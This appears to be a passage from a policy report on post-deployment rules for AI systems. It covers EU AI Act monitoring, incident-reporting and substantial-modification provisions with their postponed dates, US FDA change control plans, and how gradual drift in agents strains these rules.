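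These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to publish the technical standards that providers will use to comply.

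Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life under a written plan. Some of these data will have to come from the organisations that use the system.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

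Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they should have little effect before the new dates. But they are in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so a provider should check the amended text before assuming that the dates for these two articles have also moved.

The 15 days start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so if a fault harms patients in January and the provider learns of it in June, a report two weeks later is still on time. A company with poor monitoring would therefore face this deadline later than one with good monitoring. Article 72 partly corrects this by requiring providers to look for problems. How well it does so will depend on how much the authorities demand of the monitoring plans, because a provider could monitor thoroughly and still measure the wrong thing.

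A slow decline may also never produce a reportable incident. If a hiring system gradually gets worse at recognising good candidates, thousands of people may lose a fair chance without any single case being serious enough to report.

### Approving changes in advance in the United States

Since December 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers seek advance authorisation for some changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

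Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a sepsis model on recent patients. The new version may go into use only if its AUC on a fixed test set is at least 0.80 and has not fallen by more than 0.02 for any major group of patients. This check prevents harm from a bad update only if the update's faults show up in the test results.

The plan doesn't prevent unplanned drift. If a new disease changes the hospital's patients, the model can become less accurate even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. The plan can still shorten containment if the authorised changes include retraining, because the manufacturer can then begin as soon as monitoring reveals the decline, without waiting for a new authorisation.

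| Duty or option | When it applies | Prevents or reacts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment of high-risk systems | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Prevents | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Throughout use | Reacts, but can limit further harm | Little effect before the same dates |
| EU incident reports (Article 73) | After a serious incident | Reacts | Little effect before the same dates |
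| US change plan for medical devices | Before a planned change | Prevents | Available, but voluntary |
| US problem reports for medical devices | After a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions | Reacts | In force |

None of these duties requires a monitor to approve each action an AI system takes. The EU Act's human oversight rules come closest, since they require that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system. For an agent that can send a confidential file in a second, a stop button does more to contain harm than to prevent it.

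### Gradual drift and "substantial modification"

The EU Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This exception resembles the US change plan.

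The definition works well for a deliberate update, which has a date and someone responsible for it, but gradual drift may have neither. An agent that stores notes from earlier tasks can change its behaviour a little every week without anyone modifying it. With concept drift, the system stays the same, so it is doubtful whether there has been a change "to" the system, even if it no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirements.

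Responsibility is harder to settle when several firms are involved. Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. But an agent's behaviour can also shift because the supplier of its language model has updated that model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law treats the model and the agent built on it as separate objects, and that their providers can have different obligations. The agent's provider may have to answer for a change it neither made nor knew about.

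Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently satisfy the Act. They note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on changes in behaviour during use. The postponement, which came after their April 2026 paper, gives providers more time but doesn't remove the difficulty. Because their conclusion concerns untraceable drift, a provider that keeps records of versions, memory and actions is in a better position.

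Such a provider could also set a limit in advance. Suppose a recruitment agent's shortlisting rate for applicants over 50 falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. Each weekly change looks unimportant, but the rate falls by about 10 points in a year. If the provider compares each week only with the one before, it may never find a date on which the system changed. If its first assessment requires a review when the rate has fallen 5 points from the original, the review comes in week 25. The provider would still have to find out whether the agent, its language model or the mix of applicants had changed. A fall of less than 5 points could also already be unlawful.
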